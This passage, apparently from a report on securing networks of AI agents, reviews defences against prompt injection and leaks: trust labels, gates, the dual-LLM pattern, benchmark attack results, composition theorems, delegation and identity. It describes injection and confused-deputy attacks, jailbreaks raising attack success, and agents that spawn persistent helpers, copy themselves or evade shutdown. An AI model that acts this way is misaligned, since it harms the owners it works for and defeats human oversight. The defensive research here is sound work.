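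Under the strict rule, even the amount would make the payment untrusted, and the gate would block it. Letting the amount through is another deliberate exception, which engineers call endorsement. Endorsement raises trust in a value after a specific check, whereas a release rule lets more readers see it. A gate has to treat the two separately, as in Zhang's software, where permission to send a secret doesn't make an untrusted value trusted.

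### Other ways to limit what crosses

A one-way link restricts traffic without any labels. If the booking agent can send tracking updates to the purchasing agent and receives nothing back, the retailer's secrets can't leave by that link, although malicious instructions can still arrive. Such links are harder to build than they seem because an agent usually has to send a request before it can read anything, and the request can carry data, as the pinged address did. Agents also can't negotiate over a one-way link.

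Content filters inspect the text for secrets or malicious instructions. They are easy to add and they catch known attacks, but *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage. A filter has to recognise every way to phrase a manipulation, while an attacker needs only one that it misses. An attack between agents may also look like normal business. For example, "Our last truck leaves at noon, so please confirm now" could be true, or it could be pressure from a dishonest supplier.

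Placeholders keep sensitive values away from the agent. The purchasing agent might write "pay the agreed sum to ACCOUNT_1", and the gate fills in the number after the agent has finished. The agent can't reveal a number it has never seen, and text hidden in the number's field can't influence it. But the agent also can't reason about hidden values, so it can't choose the cheaper quote if both suppliers' prices are placeholders. According to Costa and colleagues, placeholders alone are enough only for tasks that the same steps would solve whatever the hidden data is.

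Where the content matters, a second model can read it. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. The first model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The second model's owner can require it to answer in a fixed form. If the form has room only for a price and a date, the answer can't include a hidden instruction. The second model may still report the wrong price, so its answer remains untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two of the systems below, CaMeL and FIDES, as versions of this pattern.

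Gates can also apply the norms of the setting. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that privacy means information flowing appropriately for its context, an idea she called contextual integrity. A doctor should see a patient's medication list, but a travel agent planning meals needs to know at most that the person has a food allergy. Abdelnabi and colleagues used this idea to build two gates, which they call firewalls.

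Their outgoing gate makes personal data less precise before the user's agent sees it. A home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". Their incoming gate turns an outside agent's message into a short list of permitted fields. A language model converts the message, and then an ordinary program deletes anything that doesn't fit the list. The gate replaces hotel names, which no list could cover, with placeholders such as "hotel_1" and restores the names in the replies. Shim and colleagues describe both gates as prompts to a language model. That description omits the main protection against manipulation, which is the program that checks the model's output.

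Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two gates with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the user's agent, the gates cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84% to 10% and of security attacks from 60% to 3%. The agents completed their tasks about as well with the gates as without them, and sometimes better. But each industry needs its own list of fields, which a language model derives from earlier conversations. An unusual but legitimate request may have no field, and a false price will get through if it is in the right field.

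### What five systems achieved

The table summarises five systems that track where data comes from. Three of them have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Design | Security | Effect on useful work |
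|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes a program for the task before any model reads untrusted data | Resisted all 105 attacks, with or without its rules | Completed 4 to 6 of 21 tasks with its rules and 13 to 17 without |
| FIDES | Labels everything the planning model has read and hides data that would make the label stricter | Stopped every AgentDojo attack, given suitable rules | Completed 8% to 16% more tasks than a basic agent with rules in force, and 6.3% fewer with the rules off |
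| SafeFlow | Tracks labels across a whole workflow and holds irreversible actions until the end | 12.7% of attacks succeeded | Completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% undefended |
| NeuroTaint | Searches logs afterwards for the influence of untrusted data | Found 93.5% of such influences but blocks nothing | No direct loss, but 7.9% of its alarms were false |
| SPA | Checks the labels in a complete plan before any step runs | 0.0% of attacks succeeded on single requests and 0.2% on linked requests | Task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0% and from 62.5% to 35.3% |

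CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the two models of Willison's pattern. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, so nothing the other model reads later can change the steps. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. According to Girrens and Wang, these records allow finer rules than a simple order of labels, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct rule for every tool. The CaMeL figures in the table come from Zhou and colleagues, who ran it on AgentDojo's messaging tasks as a comparison for their own system, so the figures may understate how well CaMeL can perform.

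FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan step by step and combines the labels of everything the model has read. It replaces data with a placeholder only when reading the data would make the combined label stricter. The planning model can also ask a second model for a narrow answer, such as a yes or no, which a rule may accept from an untrusted document where it would reject free text. The gain was 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, but both models are long out of date, so the gain may differ for current models. Costa and colleagues also found that attacks got through every design they tested, including their own, once they switched off the rules, so keeping instructions apart from data was not enough for these models.

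SafeFlow, the defence described earlier, follows a whole workflow. It labels sensitive sources, such as passwords, and risky actions, such as sending data outside the company. When a workflow reaches an irreversible action, SafeFlow holds the action while it examines the whole path, and releases it only if the task needs it and the target is authorised. When Dai and colleagues added jailbreaks, wordings designed to defeat a model's safety training, the share of successful attacks rose from 12.7% to between 19.1% and 32.3%. This is probably because a language model assigns some of the labels, and the fixed rules that follow can't act on a danger the model failed to mark. SafeFlow also added 8.8 seconds and 3.7 model calls to each harmful workflow, in tests with at most about ten steps.

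SPA provides the clearest evidence that these checks can make a system less useful. It makes one complete plan per request, checks every flow in it, and refuses the request if any flow breaks a rule. The planning model isn't told the reason, because repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. The label check rejected about 53% of attempts at single requests, typically because the plan used outside data in a sensitive action. Legitimate tasks also need to use outside data this way, as the retailer's invoices show.

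The security gain from those checks was small in this test. Without them, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, since a plan made in advance already resists hidden instructions. The checks stopped those four but lowered task success by 24 percentage points. The test probably understates the checks' value, since Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks hardly tested the Monday invoice problem, in which a harmful value stays in memory until it is used later. They also used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

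NeuroTaint is more an auditing tool than a gate. Cai, Wen and colleagues designed it in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) to trace three kinds of influence that are hard to follow: paraphrased text, data that changes a decision without appearing in the result, and data that an agent stores and uses days later. For paraphrases, it compares the meaning of the source with that of the final message. For decisions, it removes the suspect source and tests whether the agent would still have acted as it did. A supplier could use it after a leak to find which document caused the leak.

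Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios, on which NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. The score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which aims to block unsafe actions and accepts false alarms to do so. Cai and colleagues also count FIDES as missing cases in which a poisoned web page changes the agent's choice of tool. But Girrens and Wang say FIDES applies the label of everything the agent has read to its next action, which should catch at least some of those cases.

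### When labels accumulate until nothing may leave

Combining labels never makes them less strict. Once an agent reads one untrusted item, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. If a tenth of the items it reads are untrusted, the chance that it has read at least one after 20 items is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%. Secrecy works the same way. Once the purchasing agent has read the bank's data and the first supplier's data, a strict gate stops it from writing to anyone outside the retailer. If the owner then adds a release rule for each blocked message, the exceptions may end up allowing nearly everything.

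An owner can slow this down by labelling separate fields instead of whole documents, and by starting each task with an empty context. ELBA, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, goes further. Its agents write small programs, and a checker rejects any program that could break the owner's rules. When an agent must handle untrusted text, it starts a helper in a sealed part of the program. The helper returns a labelled result, which the first agent can pass on without opening, so that agent's own label doesn't change. Unlike the reading model in CaMeL, the helper may use tools, within the limits its label sets.

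With its rules in force, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 messaging tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Without them, it completed 14 to 18. Better design therefore recovers part of the loss, but strict rules still blocked much legitimate work.

### When a model mixes its sources

In an ordinary program, an engineer can follow a value from one line to the next. But a language model reads all its input as one sequence of text, so its output doesn't show which source each sentence came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the flows of information from different sources as an unsolved research problem.

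The cautious method is to treat every output as influenced by every input. FIDES does this for whatever its planning model has read. This works regardless of how the model mixes its inputs, but labels accumulate faster. The alternative is to estimate which inputs mattered, as NeuroTaint does, and accept some mistakes. An estimate that misses 6.5% of influences is useful in an investigation, but if a gate relied on it, an attacker could search for the influences it misses. For payments and customer data, the cautious method seems better, with placeholders and separate contexts to limit what gets mixed.

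### When a release needs judgement

Fixed rules can decide simple releases, such as a date in a date field, but not whether a paragraph about "strong seasonal demand" reveals a product launch. Shim and colleagues use a language model for this decision but restrict its input. Their system, FlowSeal, labels data using records of who owns it, and a gate outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share. A separate model then compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model isn't given the conversation, so the person asking can't argue with it or disguise the request as teamwork.

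FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the most useful alternative defence. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that uses an agent's edits to identify genuine records extracted 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. The tests did not cover malicious instructions that take over the agent. A model also still makes the final decision, which leaves the weakness that Christodorescu and colleagues describe.

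People can make the decision instead, but they tire of approving requests. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that fixed rules can settle the clear cases, so that people see fewer requests. Someone still has to write the rules. A gate can prove that every message obeyed them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open question whether the rules match what the owner intended.

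### When the model resists the attack by itself

Gates prevent some useful work, so owners may prefer to rely on better models. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. They tested Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 on 105 combinations of a messaging task and an attack. Every model resisted every attack even with the rules switched off, so on this test the rules only reduced the number of completed tasks.

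But resisting 105 known attacks is fairly weak evidence. Even if future attacks were of the same kind, a true success rate of up to 2.8% would be consistent with that result, and real attackers adapt. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by making the helper agents obey any instruction in the text they read. Between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without rules, depending on the model, while none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. The rules also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 67%–76% to 40%–48%.

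An owner therefore has to weigh a steady loss of useful work against a rare but possibly large failure. For requests for quotations, a good model and a light filter may be enough. For changes to an account number, a fixed rule seems worthwhile, because it blocks few legitimate actions and a single successful attack could be expensive.

### Which protocols and gateways carry labels

The protocols that connect agents seem to offer little support for labels. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them across organisations. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare such protocols to the early Internet, with powerful connections and minimal security. FlowSeal and Zhang's software both work with MCP, but each keeps its labels in software on one owner's side. It is unclear whether any commercial gateway in late 2026 accepts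 and enforces labels from another owner's agent.

This matters less under singular governance, where one owner can run the same gate everywhere. A marketplace could require its members to use a common label format and honour one another's labels, but it would need a way to check that they do. In an open environment, the retailer is safest assuming that everything it receives is untrusted and that the receiver may share anything it sends. Zhang says his own system can't prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery. If the carrier's agent passes the delivery date to a rival retailer, the first retailer's gate can't detect or stop the message.

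## Why separately secure systems can leak when joined

Each owner can examine only its own side of a link, so it can usually show only that its own system is secure. In the late 1980s the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough showed that systems that are secure separately can leak when joined. So even if one auditor proves that the first supplier's sales agent never reveals confidential orders, and another proves the same about the carrier's booking agent, those proofs don't establish that the two companies can safely connect their agents.

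### What it means to reveal nothing

The classic definition of confidentiality in a system is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. It divides inputs and outputs into secret and public ones, and assumes an observer with low clearance who sees only the public ones. A system satisfies noninterference if removing the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs leaves the public outputs unchanged. In symbols, *L*(*x*) = *L*(*x*′) for every input sequence *x*, where *L*(*x*) denotes the public outputs that follow *x*, and *x*′ is *x* without its secret inputs.

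This is a strict test. If the sales agent publishes its stock level and a confidential order lowers the figure, the agent fails, even if it never mentions the order.

The test also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. An agent that times its messages at random might behave differently in two runs for reasons unrelated to any secret. Ian Sutherland's deducibility security, from 1986, covers such systems with a weaker condition. Every possible public observation must be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so an observer can never rule any of those sequences out.

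### Two secure systems that leak together

McCullough's counterexample appears in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which he co-wrote. The counterexample uses two abstract machines, which we replace here with the sales agent and the booking agent.

Each agent counts the confidential messages it receives and sends, and may send one of its own at any time. The sales agent chooses when to publicly announce closing time. Both agents then stop counting, and each publishes whether its count is odd or even.

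Each agent is secure on its own. If a rival retailer sees the sales agent report "odd", one confidential order may have arrived, or none may have arrived and the agent may have sent one message of its own. Because the rival can't see the outgoing messages, either report is consistent with any secret inputs. The same is true of the booking agent.

Now suppose the two companies connect their agents, so that each agent's confidential messages go to the other.

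| Event | Sales agent's count | Booking agent's count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales agent sends the booking agent a confidential message | 1 | 1 |
| Booking agent sends one back | 2 | 2 |
| The retailer's confidential order reaches the sales agent | 3 | 2 |
| Sales agent sends the booking agent another message | 4 | 3 |
| Sales agent announces closing time | 4 | 3 |
| Both agents publish their reports | Even | Odd |

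Without the retailer's order, both counts would be 3 and both reports would be "odd". In general, if the agents exchange *s* messages and receive *a* and *b* secret inputs from outside, their counts are *s* + *a* and *s* + *b*. The counts add up to 2*s* + *a* + *b*, and since 2*s* is even, the reports differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. So if the reports differ, at least one secret input must have arrived, and if they match, the total number of secret inputs was even, possibly zero.

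Both proofs were correct. But once the systems are joined, both reports count the same unseen messages, so these cancel out when the reports are compared and can no longer explain a difference between them. If the booking agent sent its confidential messages to someone other than the sales agent, those messages could again explain any difference, and the leak would disappear.

The leak in the example reveals only whether a number is odd or even, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

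### When joining creates a leak from nothing

Deducibility security considers only whether an explanation is possible, however unlikely it may be. Suppose one confidential order arrives on half of all days, and the sales agent independently sends one confidential message of its own on one day in ten. An "odd" report then raises the probability of an order that day from 50% to 90%. The agent still meets the definition because its own message could explain the report. One might therefore suspect that joining systems only makes existing leaks worse.

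In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) used another of McCullough's examples to show that joining systems can also create a leak where none existed. In a rough version for the retailer, when someone publicly asks an agent whether it is idle, the agent answers "idle" half the time if it has no confidential request to process, and otherwise stays silent. Each agent alone works so fast that it is always idle when asked, so its answers reveal nothing.

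Once joined, the agents pass any confidential request back and forth indefinitely, so one of them always has it. Both answer "idle" 25% of the time when no request is circulating, but never when one is. This assumes messages arrive instantly, because otherwise both agents could be idle while a request was in transit.

A malicious program that can start or block such requests could use the difference to send information to an outsider. McLean puts the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, although his probabilities give 0.16. At that rate, sending one yes-or-no answer takes about six uses on average, so an attacker with enough time could send a long secret.

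### Stronger properties that survive joining

McCullough's repair was a stronger property called restrictiveness. It concerns a system's public state, meaning the facts about its past that affect its future public behaviour, and makes three demands:

- The system accepts any input at any time, because a refusal could reveal something about its state.
- A secret input leaves the public state unchanged, and a public input has the same public effect whatever secrets the system holds.
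- Two states that differ only in their secrets can produce the same public outputs, and afterwards still differ only in their secrets.

The booking agent fails the second demand. If a confidential message reaches it just before the closing announcement, it has no time to restore its count by sending another message, so its report changes. The sales agent doesn't have this problem because it chooses when to close and can send one more message first. The booking agent could pass by choosing its report at random, but the report would then be useless.

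Brackin and colleagues prove that joining two restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. A secret input may cause one system to send secret messages to the second, but those messages can't change the second system's public state. The same result therefore holds when the combined system is joined to a third restrictive system.

McLean's theory describes several security properties in terms of runs, which are complete histories of a system's inputs and outputs. Each property corresponds to a way of combining parts of two possible runs into a third history. A system has the property if it could produce every history combined in that way. The table shows what happens when two joined systems have the same property.

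| Property | What must also be a possible run | Joined one way | Joined in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The secret events of any run with the public events of any other | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Any run with all its secret events removed | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | The secret inputs of any run with the public events of any other, with secret outputs free to change | Survives | May fail |
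| Generalized noninference | Any run with its secret inputs removed, with secret outputs free to change | Survives | May fail |

The two properties that still hold when systems are connected in a loop have drawbacks. Separability forbids public events from affecting secret ones, so a purchasing agent that uses public prices to plan confidential orders would violate it. Noninference allows this, but it guarantees only that, whatever an observer sees, it is possible that nothing secret happened. The observer may still be able to rule out a particular secret order.

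### Why loops are the hard case

If messages go only from the sales agent to the booking agent, a proof can start with a run of the sales agent that has the required secret inputs, then add a run of the booking agent that fits the messages it receives. Nothing the booking agent does can invalidate the run already chosen for the sales agent.

In a loop, the booking agent's replies go back to the sales agent, which may then have to act differently and send different messages, and so on. McLean points out that for any given moment there may be two runs that fit together until then, even though no two runs fit together forever. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives joining when there is no feedback, and gave a method for joining systems with feedback that preserves it.

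The result for one-way connections doesn't help the retailer much, because all 13 message links in the example are part of some loop. Even the booking agent's tracking updates, which get no direct reply, can affect the purchasing agent's next order, which affects the sales agent's next booking.

Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, showed how the requirements depend on the connection. To prove that an observer can't rule out a secret input, one adds that input to a run and adjusts other unseen events until the run is possible again. Mantel's conditions depend on where these adjustments have effects:

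| Where the adjustments have effects | What the systems must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Only inside the system that makes them | Nothing more than the property being proved |
| In one direction, from one system to the other | The affected system can take in extra secret events without changing what the public sees |
| In both directions | Both systems can do this, and the receiver of a public message can also cope with a secret event immediately before it, without involving the other system in between |

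The booking agent fails the last condition. To restore its count before the closing announcement, it would have to send the sales agent a message, which would change the sales agent's count too.

Mantel used these conditions to define weakened forward correctability, which a joined system has whenever each of its parts does, however they are connected. It is less strict than forward correctability, an earlier property that another researcher had described as the weakest of its kind. Systems can therefore be joined safely under somewhat milder conditions than researchers had thought, but when they are connected in a loop, it is still not enough for each system to keep its own secrets.

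### What certificates for separate agents can promise

These results show that certifying each part of a system does not certify the whole. A marketplace that certified each of the five agents for deducibility security would have no guarantee that the five were secure when connected. It could instead require a property that still holds when agents are connected in a loop, or examine the connected agents together.

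The certificates of joined systems also have to refer to the same property. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that formally verified systems use different specifications of noninterference, often with small variations that make it harder to understand what each one guarantees. Two owners could therefore both truthfully claim noninterference but have proved different properties.

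An update can invalidate a certificate even if it adds no new behaviour. McLean notes that properties of this kind may fail when a developer removes some of a system's possible behaviours. Suppose the supplier updates its sales agent so that it no longer sends confidential messages of its own. The new version does nothing the old one couldn't have done, but an "odd" report now proves that an order arrived, because the agent's own messages can no longer explain it.

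Not every combination leaks. McLean describes a system that repeats its public inputs and produces random secret outputs, and it satisfies generalized noninterference even when connected in a loop with a copy of itself. If no theorem applies, the joined system may still be secure, but someone has to check it.

### How far the theorems apply to AI agents

The theorems require an exact account of what each system can do, and nobody has one for a language model. A model also usually picks each word at random from a list of probabilities, so unless the software excludes unlikely words, it could produce almost any reply whatever secret it holds. A sales agent could therefore formally satisfy deducibility security while quoting the retailer's confidential discount in most of its replies. Restrictiveness has the same weakness, since it also concerns only what is possible. A useful guarantee for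 a language model would have to limit how much a secret changes the probabilities.

The theorems are more useful for the software around the model. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program, even a malicious one, cannot harm secrecy if it receives data only at or below its own secrecy level, sends data only at or above that level, and the other components are restrictive. The program itself then needs no inspection. Mantel finds that components satisfy most of these properties automatically if they never handle confidential data or never do anything an outsider can see. A model could therefore read the retailer's secrets if a gate kept all the model's output at the same secrecy level. The proof would then have to cover the gate and any other component that handles both secret and public data.

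Agents that do business rarely stay within such limits. The delivery date depends on the retailer's secret bank balance, so the release rule that lets the carrier see the date intentionally breaks strict noninterference. A proof would have to treat the date as public, and would then not cover what the carrier can infer from it. Brackin and colleagues also assume that the systems affect each other only through the messages they exchange. Two agents that share a server or compete for the same trucks may violate this assumption.

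Zhang's recent work sets out four rules for the software that runs an owner's agents. Under one of them, an agent can give itself new tools or start helper agents without gaining authority over anything that already exists. Zhang's tests of the design found no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, and Zhang describes the separate results with real models as specific to the configuration tested. Such evidence is weaker than a proof, which would cover every case that meets its assumptions. The rules also cover only agents that belong to the same owner.

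## Who may ask whom to act

An agent can do harm with the powers it holds even if it leaks no information, so a gate for requests has to check whose authority the sender is using and whether that authority covers the action. Suppose the first supplier's sales agent writes to the bank's payment agent, "Please pay invoice 118 from the retailer's account." The invoice is genuine and the bank is allowed to know about it, so a gate that checks only who may read the message would let it pass, even though the supplier has no right to spend the retailer's money. Trusting the sender's information isn't enough either. The carrier can't order a payment, even if its proof of delivery is completely reliable.

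Zhang therefore separates the check on whether an agent may perform an operation from the check on whether data may reach its recipient. Passing one never makes up for failing the other, and a person's approval can't replace a missing permission.

### The confused deputy

Engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone gets it to use its own authority for an action that person isn't authorized to take. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there, and these included the billing records. When one user named the billing file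 as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy explains why the compiler couldn't just check the name. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had a right to write to that one. A check for the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler held two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and couldn't specify which it was using for a given file.

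Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, so knowing the file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

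An agent that trusts messages from other agents has the same flaw as the compiler. For example, the sales agent might ask the purchasing agent to "have the bank release the deposit". If the purchasing agent treats this as part of its task, it passes the instruction to the payment agent, and every identity check succeeds because the instruction comes from the right customer. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a related case, an agent that lacks permission for an action sets up a second agent to take it.

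Capabilities solve less of the problem for agents than for a compiler. The purchasing agent needs permission to pay both suppliers, and a persuasive message could lead it to use a valid permission at the wrong time. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relates this to the integrity rules behind the trust labels described earlier. An owner still needs those labels to limit who can influence an agent, even when narrow permissions limit what it can do if confused.

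### How to delegate a task

Sound delegation starts with a named principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps: verify the principal's identity, then link it to the agent or its actions. Many agents instead use their principal's own login, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) calls impersonation. If the retailer's agent did this, the bank's log would show a payment by the retailer but not whether a person or an agent made it. With proper delegation, the credential names both the retailer that gave the authority and the agent using it.

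Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, as it does for joined logs. Two copies of the purchasing agent may serve departments with different budgets, so a supplier that knows only that the purchasing agent placed an order can't tell whether the order was within budget. Separate identities also let the retailer stop one copy and leave the other running.

A permission should state a purpose, a maximum amount and an end date. A time limit alone is weak protection against an agent that can make a payment every second. South and colleagues suggest limiting the number of uses instead, so that an agent permitted three payments can make only three, however late the owner notices a problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records such limits in signed documents. The user signs a general instruction first and the specific purchase later. For tasks approved in advance, the agent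 can produce the second document itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

When an agent passes part of its task on, the new permission should be narrower than the old one. In the example, the chain might look like this:

| Who receives the permission | Purpose | Maximum | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Restock from either supplier | $20,000 | 30 days |
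| Helper agent for one order | Buy 200 cases from the first supplier | $8,000 | 1 day |
| Payment agent | Pay for that order to the account on file | $7,600, once | 2 hours |

An owner can enforce the narrowing by having the agent ask a central server for a reduced permission each time it delegates. This makes permissions easier to withdraw later but adds a delay. Alternatively, the agent can hold a cryptographic token that it can restrict further without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but South and colleagues describe withdrawal as largely unsolved, because the issuer has no clear way to reach copies that agents have already passed on.

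Narrowing each permission separately doesn't control the total. If the purchasing agent may spend $20,000 and gives three helpers a limit of $10,000 each, no helper has more authority than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $30,000. The helpers therefore have to draw on one shared budget. Zhang's software tracks budgets across the hierarchy of agents.

The last part is a fresh check at the moment of action, which Reid and colleagues recommend for every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They also warn against treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. Returning an agent to a saved state after an error poses a similar danger, because the saved copy may contain permissions the owner has since withdrawn. In Zhang's software, the withdrawal overrides the saved copy.

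### A limit that changed during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues illustrate the need to recheck an agent's authority with the example of a company that buys server hardware through a marketplace. The company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't reverse the deal on its own, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

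If the agreed price was $14,000, a fresh check just before closing would have found the $10,000 limit and blocked the deal. This remedy takes the least effort and needs no cooperation from the supplier. But it would have failed if the person had noticed the mistake an hour after closing, because the system would still have shown a $20,000 limit.

A confirmation of terms could have caught the mistake even then. Before either side commits, both agents state the quantity, price and delivery date in a fixed format. A person who saw "$14,000" might have realised that the original limit was wrong. The statements would also reveal a misunderstanding between the agents, such as a price that one of them took to include tax. But they protect the budget only if a person or a gate with the current limit checks them, because an agent that still relies on the old limit will let the deal go through.

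A cancellation period helps after both of these have failed. If the marketplace had given each side 24 hours to withdraw, the company could have cancelled the purchase. But the supplier would have had to reserve the hardware for a day without knowing whether the sale would stand. If it ships at once or commits its own subcontractors, cancelling becomes much harder.

The supplier could also ask for proof of the agent's authority, but the agent's spending limit is a commercial secret because it reveals the most the buyer can pay. Cryptographic methods can show whether a price is within the limit without revealing the limit itself, but a supplier that can ask repeatedly can still work out the limit. If the limit is at most $20,000 and set in steps of $100, eight well-chosen questions are enough. The buyer should therefore answer only once, for the final price.

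### Helper agents that outlive their parent

Stopping an agent or withdrawing its permission may leave its helpers running. If the retailer shuts down its purchasing agent after a faulty order, three helpers that the agent had already started may go on ordering stock unsupervised. Reid and colleagues describe three remedies.

The first is to pass the shutdown on, so that stopping an agent also stops every helper below it. A crashed agent can't do this, so the software that runs the agents should keep its own list of helpers and stop them directly.

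Expiry times stop helpers that the signal misses. A helper with a 30-minute lifetime stops within 30 minutes even if nobody remembers it. This limit fails if the helper can start a replacement with a new 30 minutes, because the replacements could continue indefinitely. A helper's expiry time should therefore never be later than its parent's.

Caps on the number of helpers and orders limit the damage in the meantime. If each agent starts three helpers and each of those starts three more, the fifth generation alone contains 243 agents. With a cap of ten helpers, each able to place two orders a minute for 30 minutes, the retailer faces at most 600 unwanted orders. That is still far too many, so the retailer would also want a cap on total spending.

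None of this applies to agents with other owners. If the supplier's agent has booked a truck for the cancelled order, the retailer can't shut that agent down. It can only withdraw the permission it gave the agent and notify the supplier. South and colleagues describe a protocol, the Shared Signals Framework, that sends such notices between organisations in near real time. They distinguish between revoking an agent's access and removing the agent, which also deletes its registration and its entries in other companies' access lists. If these remain after revocation, an attacker could use them later.

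Reid and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility for open environments, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Resource caps could partly contain this, but Reid and colleagues consider the problem to be at the edge of what the company that deployed the agent can handle.

### Identity standards in late 2026

South and colleagues concluded in an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, that existing standards can support most of this inside one company but much less between companies. OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, works well when one organisation controls the agents and their tools. It may fall short when agents work across organisations, run unattended for long periods or act for several people at once.

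The protocols that connect agents have similar gaps. MCP began without authentication and later adopted OAuth. Its rules cover an agent's access to a tool server, but the server's access to the service behind it often depends on custom code. MCP registration also let any program sign up without a link to an accountable person or company. A2A outlines how agents should authenticate but does not specify how one agent can restrict what the next may do.

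South and colleagues point to guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, for a useful design that predates these protocols. The design separates the component that decides whether to allow an action from the component that enforces the decision. The retailer could then change a spending limit in one place, and every gate that relies on the deciding component would apply it.

Payment companies have since moved ahead of the general standards. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services in the same period. These services show that identified agents can work at commercial scale, although each covers only its own payment network.

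Outside such networks, the remaining problems are mostly about adoption. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for portable credentials mature, but agents still lack the trusted issuer that websites have. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult if no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) also calls standardising agent protocols a key challenge and describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

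### What accountability costs

Identifying agents makes it easier to find the party responsible for them, and Chan and colleagues expect companies to deal more readily with agents whose owners they can pursue. It also stops one participant from posing as many, for example to inflate its reputation. But the records that link a payment to an agent can also link everything else the agent does. South and colleagues warn that this could produce detailed profiles of the people behind agents. Websites might also admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones, which would pressure everyone to give up anonymity.

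Linking an agent to an identity doesn't require publishing the identity. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action. A credential could also prove that a real person is responsible without revealing who. South and colleagues see promise in such methods but consider fitting them into existing standards and legal requirements a significant challenge.

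*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent only when there is a reason to. An investigator places a distinctive marker in content that the agent processes, and the company that supplies the agent searches for the marker to identify the owner. The method needs no universal register. In tests on real agents, simple text markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and markers based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method works only if the supplier can and will run the search, so it would probably not work for agents that people run on their own computers.

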